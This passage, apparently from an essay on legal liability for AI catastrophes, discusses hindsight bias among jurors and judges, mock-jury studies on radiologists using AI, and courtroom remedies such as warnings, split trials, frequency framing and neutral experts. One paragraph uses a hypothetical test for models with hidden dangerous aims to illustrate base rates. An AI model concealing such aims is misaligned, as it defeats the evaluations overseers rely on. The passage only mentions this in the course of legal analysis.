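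An AI developer therefore has a reason not to do the calculation the Hand formula calls for. Suppose its staff write that a $150 million safeguard would avert only $80 million in expected harm, so the company should skip it. If their figures are right, the company has taken reasonable care. But after a catastrophe, jurors would see a memo in which the company decided that preventing mass death was too expensive. A developer that rated the risk "low" without calculating the expected harm might anger them less.

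### Whether judges do better

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich have tested how knowing an outcome affects judges. In a 2001 study, 167 federal magistrate judges read about a lawsuit that had gone to appeal. Those who knew how the appeal had ended were much more likely to say they would have predicted that result. But in later experiments with more than 900 judges, knowing whether a police search had found anything made little difference to rulings on whether the police had good reason to search. Judges have many precedents to guide them on searches but none on AI catastrophes.

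In *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, a study of almost 100 judges, Viscusi found that judges avoided many of the mistakes jurors make but still made systematic errors, particularly about improbable events with large losses. He reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that jurors' errors in applying negligence rules were also especially large in such cases. Judges therefore probably have some advantage over jurors, but an AI catastrophe is the kind of case in which judges are least reliable.

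Judges are sometimes harder on defendants than jurors are. In *Helling*, the jurors knew that the patient had lost most of her sight and still found for the doctors, but the judges overruled them. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* describes a study in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 8,000 cases that juries had tried. The judges agreed with the jury in 79% of the personal injury cases. When they disagreed, the juries were no more likely than the judges to favor the plaintiff.

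### Mock trials and real ones

Neil Vidmar, a leading jury researcher, argued that experiments of this kind prove little about real trials. Participants usually decide alone, on very little evidence, and often without the instructions and arguments that real jurors hear. Lempert makes similar criticisms of the railroad experiment, which used a 15-minute video. In a real trial, the railroad's lawyers would have gone through in great detail what the company knew before the accident.

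Real jurors also deliberate, but deliberation could increase the effect of a bias. Suppose each member of a twelve-person jury independently has a 24% chance of initially favoring the plaintiff, like the members of the city committee. The chance that at least seven of them do is about 1%. If each has a 57% chance, like the jurors in that experiment, the chance of such a majority is about 58%. If juries followed their initial majorities, a moderate bias in individuals would therefore produce a very large difference in verdicts. In experiments by Sunstein and others on punitive damages, awards became larger and less predictable after mock jurors deliberated.

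The critics are right that nobody should apply the 57% figure to real juries. But Kamin and Rachlinski list studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons, nurses and voters, among others, and it would be surprising if jurors didn't show it too. They also point out that most lawsuits settle. The lawyers who negotiate settlements also know the outcome, and they have to predict what jurors would do.

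### Mock jurors and AI

Recent mock-juror experiments involving AI have been about medicine. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarizes one about a radiologist accused of missing something on a scan. Participants were more inclined to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had flagged the problem, and less inclined if they saw data on the system's accuracy, specifically its error rates according to AJMC (2026), a medical journal's news service.

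The same team published another experiment in March 2026. Participants considered a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke who needed a brain scan before doctors could safely give a drug that might worsen any bleeding, according to AJMC. The researchers varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice when using AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants saw the radiologist's liability as less serious when the radiologist read the scan twice.

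No study appears to have tested how jurors judge a catastrophic AI risk. The medical experiments are a poor substitute, because they involve one patient, a doctor instead of a developer, and an error rate that researchers can measure. They do suggest that jurors can use error rates when they have them, and that a developer would look worse to them if it had ignored an alert from its own monitoring software.

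### Warnings and alternative outcomes

The simplest remedy is for the judge to warn jurors about hindsight. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, the judge told some jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. Other researchers have had some success by making people write down reasons things might have gone differently. A court could require this on the verdict form, although Kamin and Rachlinski did not test that.

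Kneer and Skoczeń tested three stronger remedies with the story about Ms. Russel. The table shows how much higher people's ratings were after a fatal flood than after no flood, in standard deviations (the typical spread of the answers). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Remedy | Probability of a flood | Negligence | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.18 |
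| Estimate the probability before learning the outcome | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Read an alternative ending | not significant | not significant | 0.44 |
| Hear an expert state the probability | 0.10 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.63 |

Estimating the probability first helped only a little, and jurors couldn't do this after a catastrophe because every potential juror would already know what had happened. The alternative ending worked much better than the judge's warning in the drawbridge experiment, perhaps because people read a specific story in which no flood came and didn't have to imagine one. A developer's lawyers could similarly describe in detail how the same model might have run for years without harm.

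Better instructions about the law may not help much. In his 2002 article, Viscusi found that mock jurors were unable or unwilling to follow model instructions designed to produce efficient punitive damages.

### Splitting the trial

A court can hold a separate trial on liability before jurors hear about damages. Kamin and Rachlinski cite research suggesting that juries find defendants liable less often in these trials. A separate trial may reduce the effect of severity because jurors don't hear the details of the victims' suffering while they decide whether the defendant was careless. It doesn't remove hindsight, because jurors still know there was an accident.

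Some scholars have proposed going further and hiding the outcome until jurors have decided whether the defendant was negligent. This might remove hindsight bias, but Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that a court could keep jurors from realizing that something had gone wrong. A court clearly couldn't do so after a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people. Hiding the outcome might be more practical in a suit over a small accident, where the judge could ask jurors to assess a developer's safety testing before telling them which failure had led to the suit.

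### Frequencies instead of percentages

Many people reason better about counts than about percentages. In a 1995 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, people solved 16% of problems correctly when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used frequencies.

The earlier example of a test for hidden aims shows why. One model in 1,000 is dangerous, and the test catches 18% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Few jurors could work out from these percentages how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous. The calculation is easier to follow with counts. Out of 100,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models are dangerous.

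Stating a risk as a frequency can also make it more frightening. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and colleagues, 21% of clinicians refused to discharge a psychiatric patient with a 20% chance of becoming violent. When the researchers wrote instead that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused. The risk was the same, but the second wording made the clinicians picture violent people. A plaintiff's lawyer would therefore prefer to talk about one catastrophe in every 1,000 releases, while the developer's lawyer would prefer to talk about a 0.1% risk.

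### A neutral expert's estimate

When an expert told people the probability, this almost removed the effect of the outcome on their estimates of the flood risk. This is the most promising result for courts, which can appoint their own experts, and it supports Lempert's suggestion about the vaccine. But more than half of the participants still rated the risk above the expert's 5%.

The experiment also had no opposing expert. In a trial over an AI catastrophe, jurors might hear risk estimates from 0.01% to 20%, and hindsight would give them a reason to believe the highest. A neutral panel could hear the competing experts and report one estimate or a range, but Kneer and Skoczeń did not test how jurors respond to a range.

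The panel might do better to tell jurors only whether the risk was above the break-even probability, since the Hand formula doesn't require an exact figure. Jurors could not reliably make that comparison themselves. In the drawbridge experiment, jurors who held the city liable estimated the yearly risk at about 18% on average, while those who found it not liable estimated about 7%. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that many jurors first decided which side of the 10% cut-off the risk was on and then picked a number to match.
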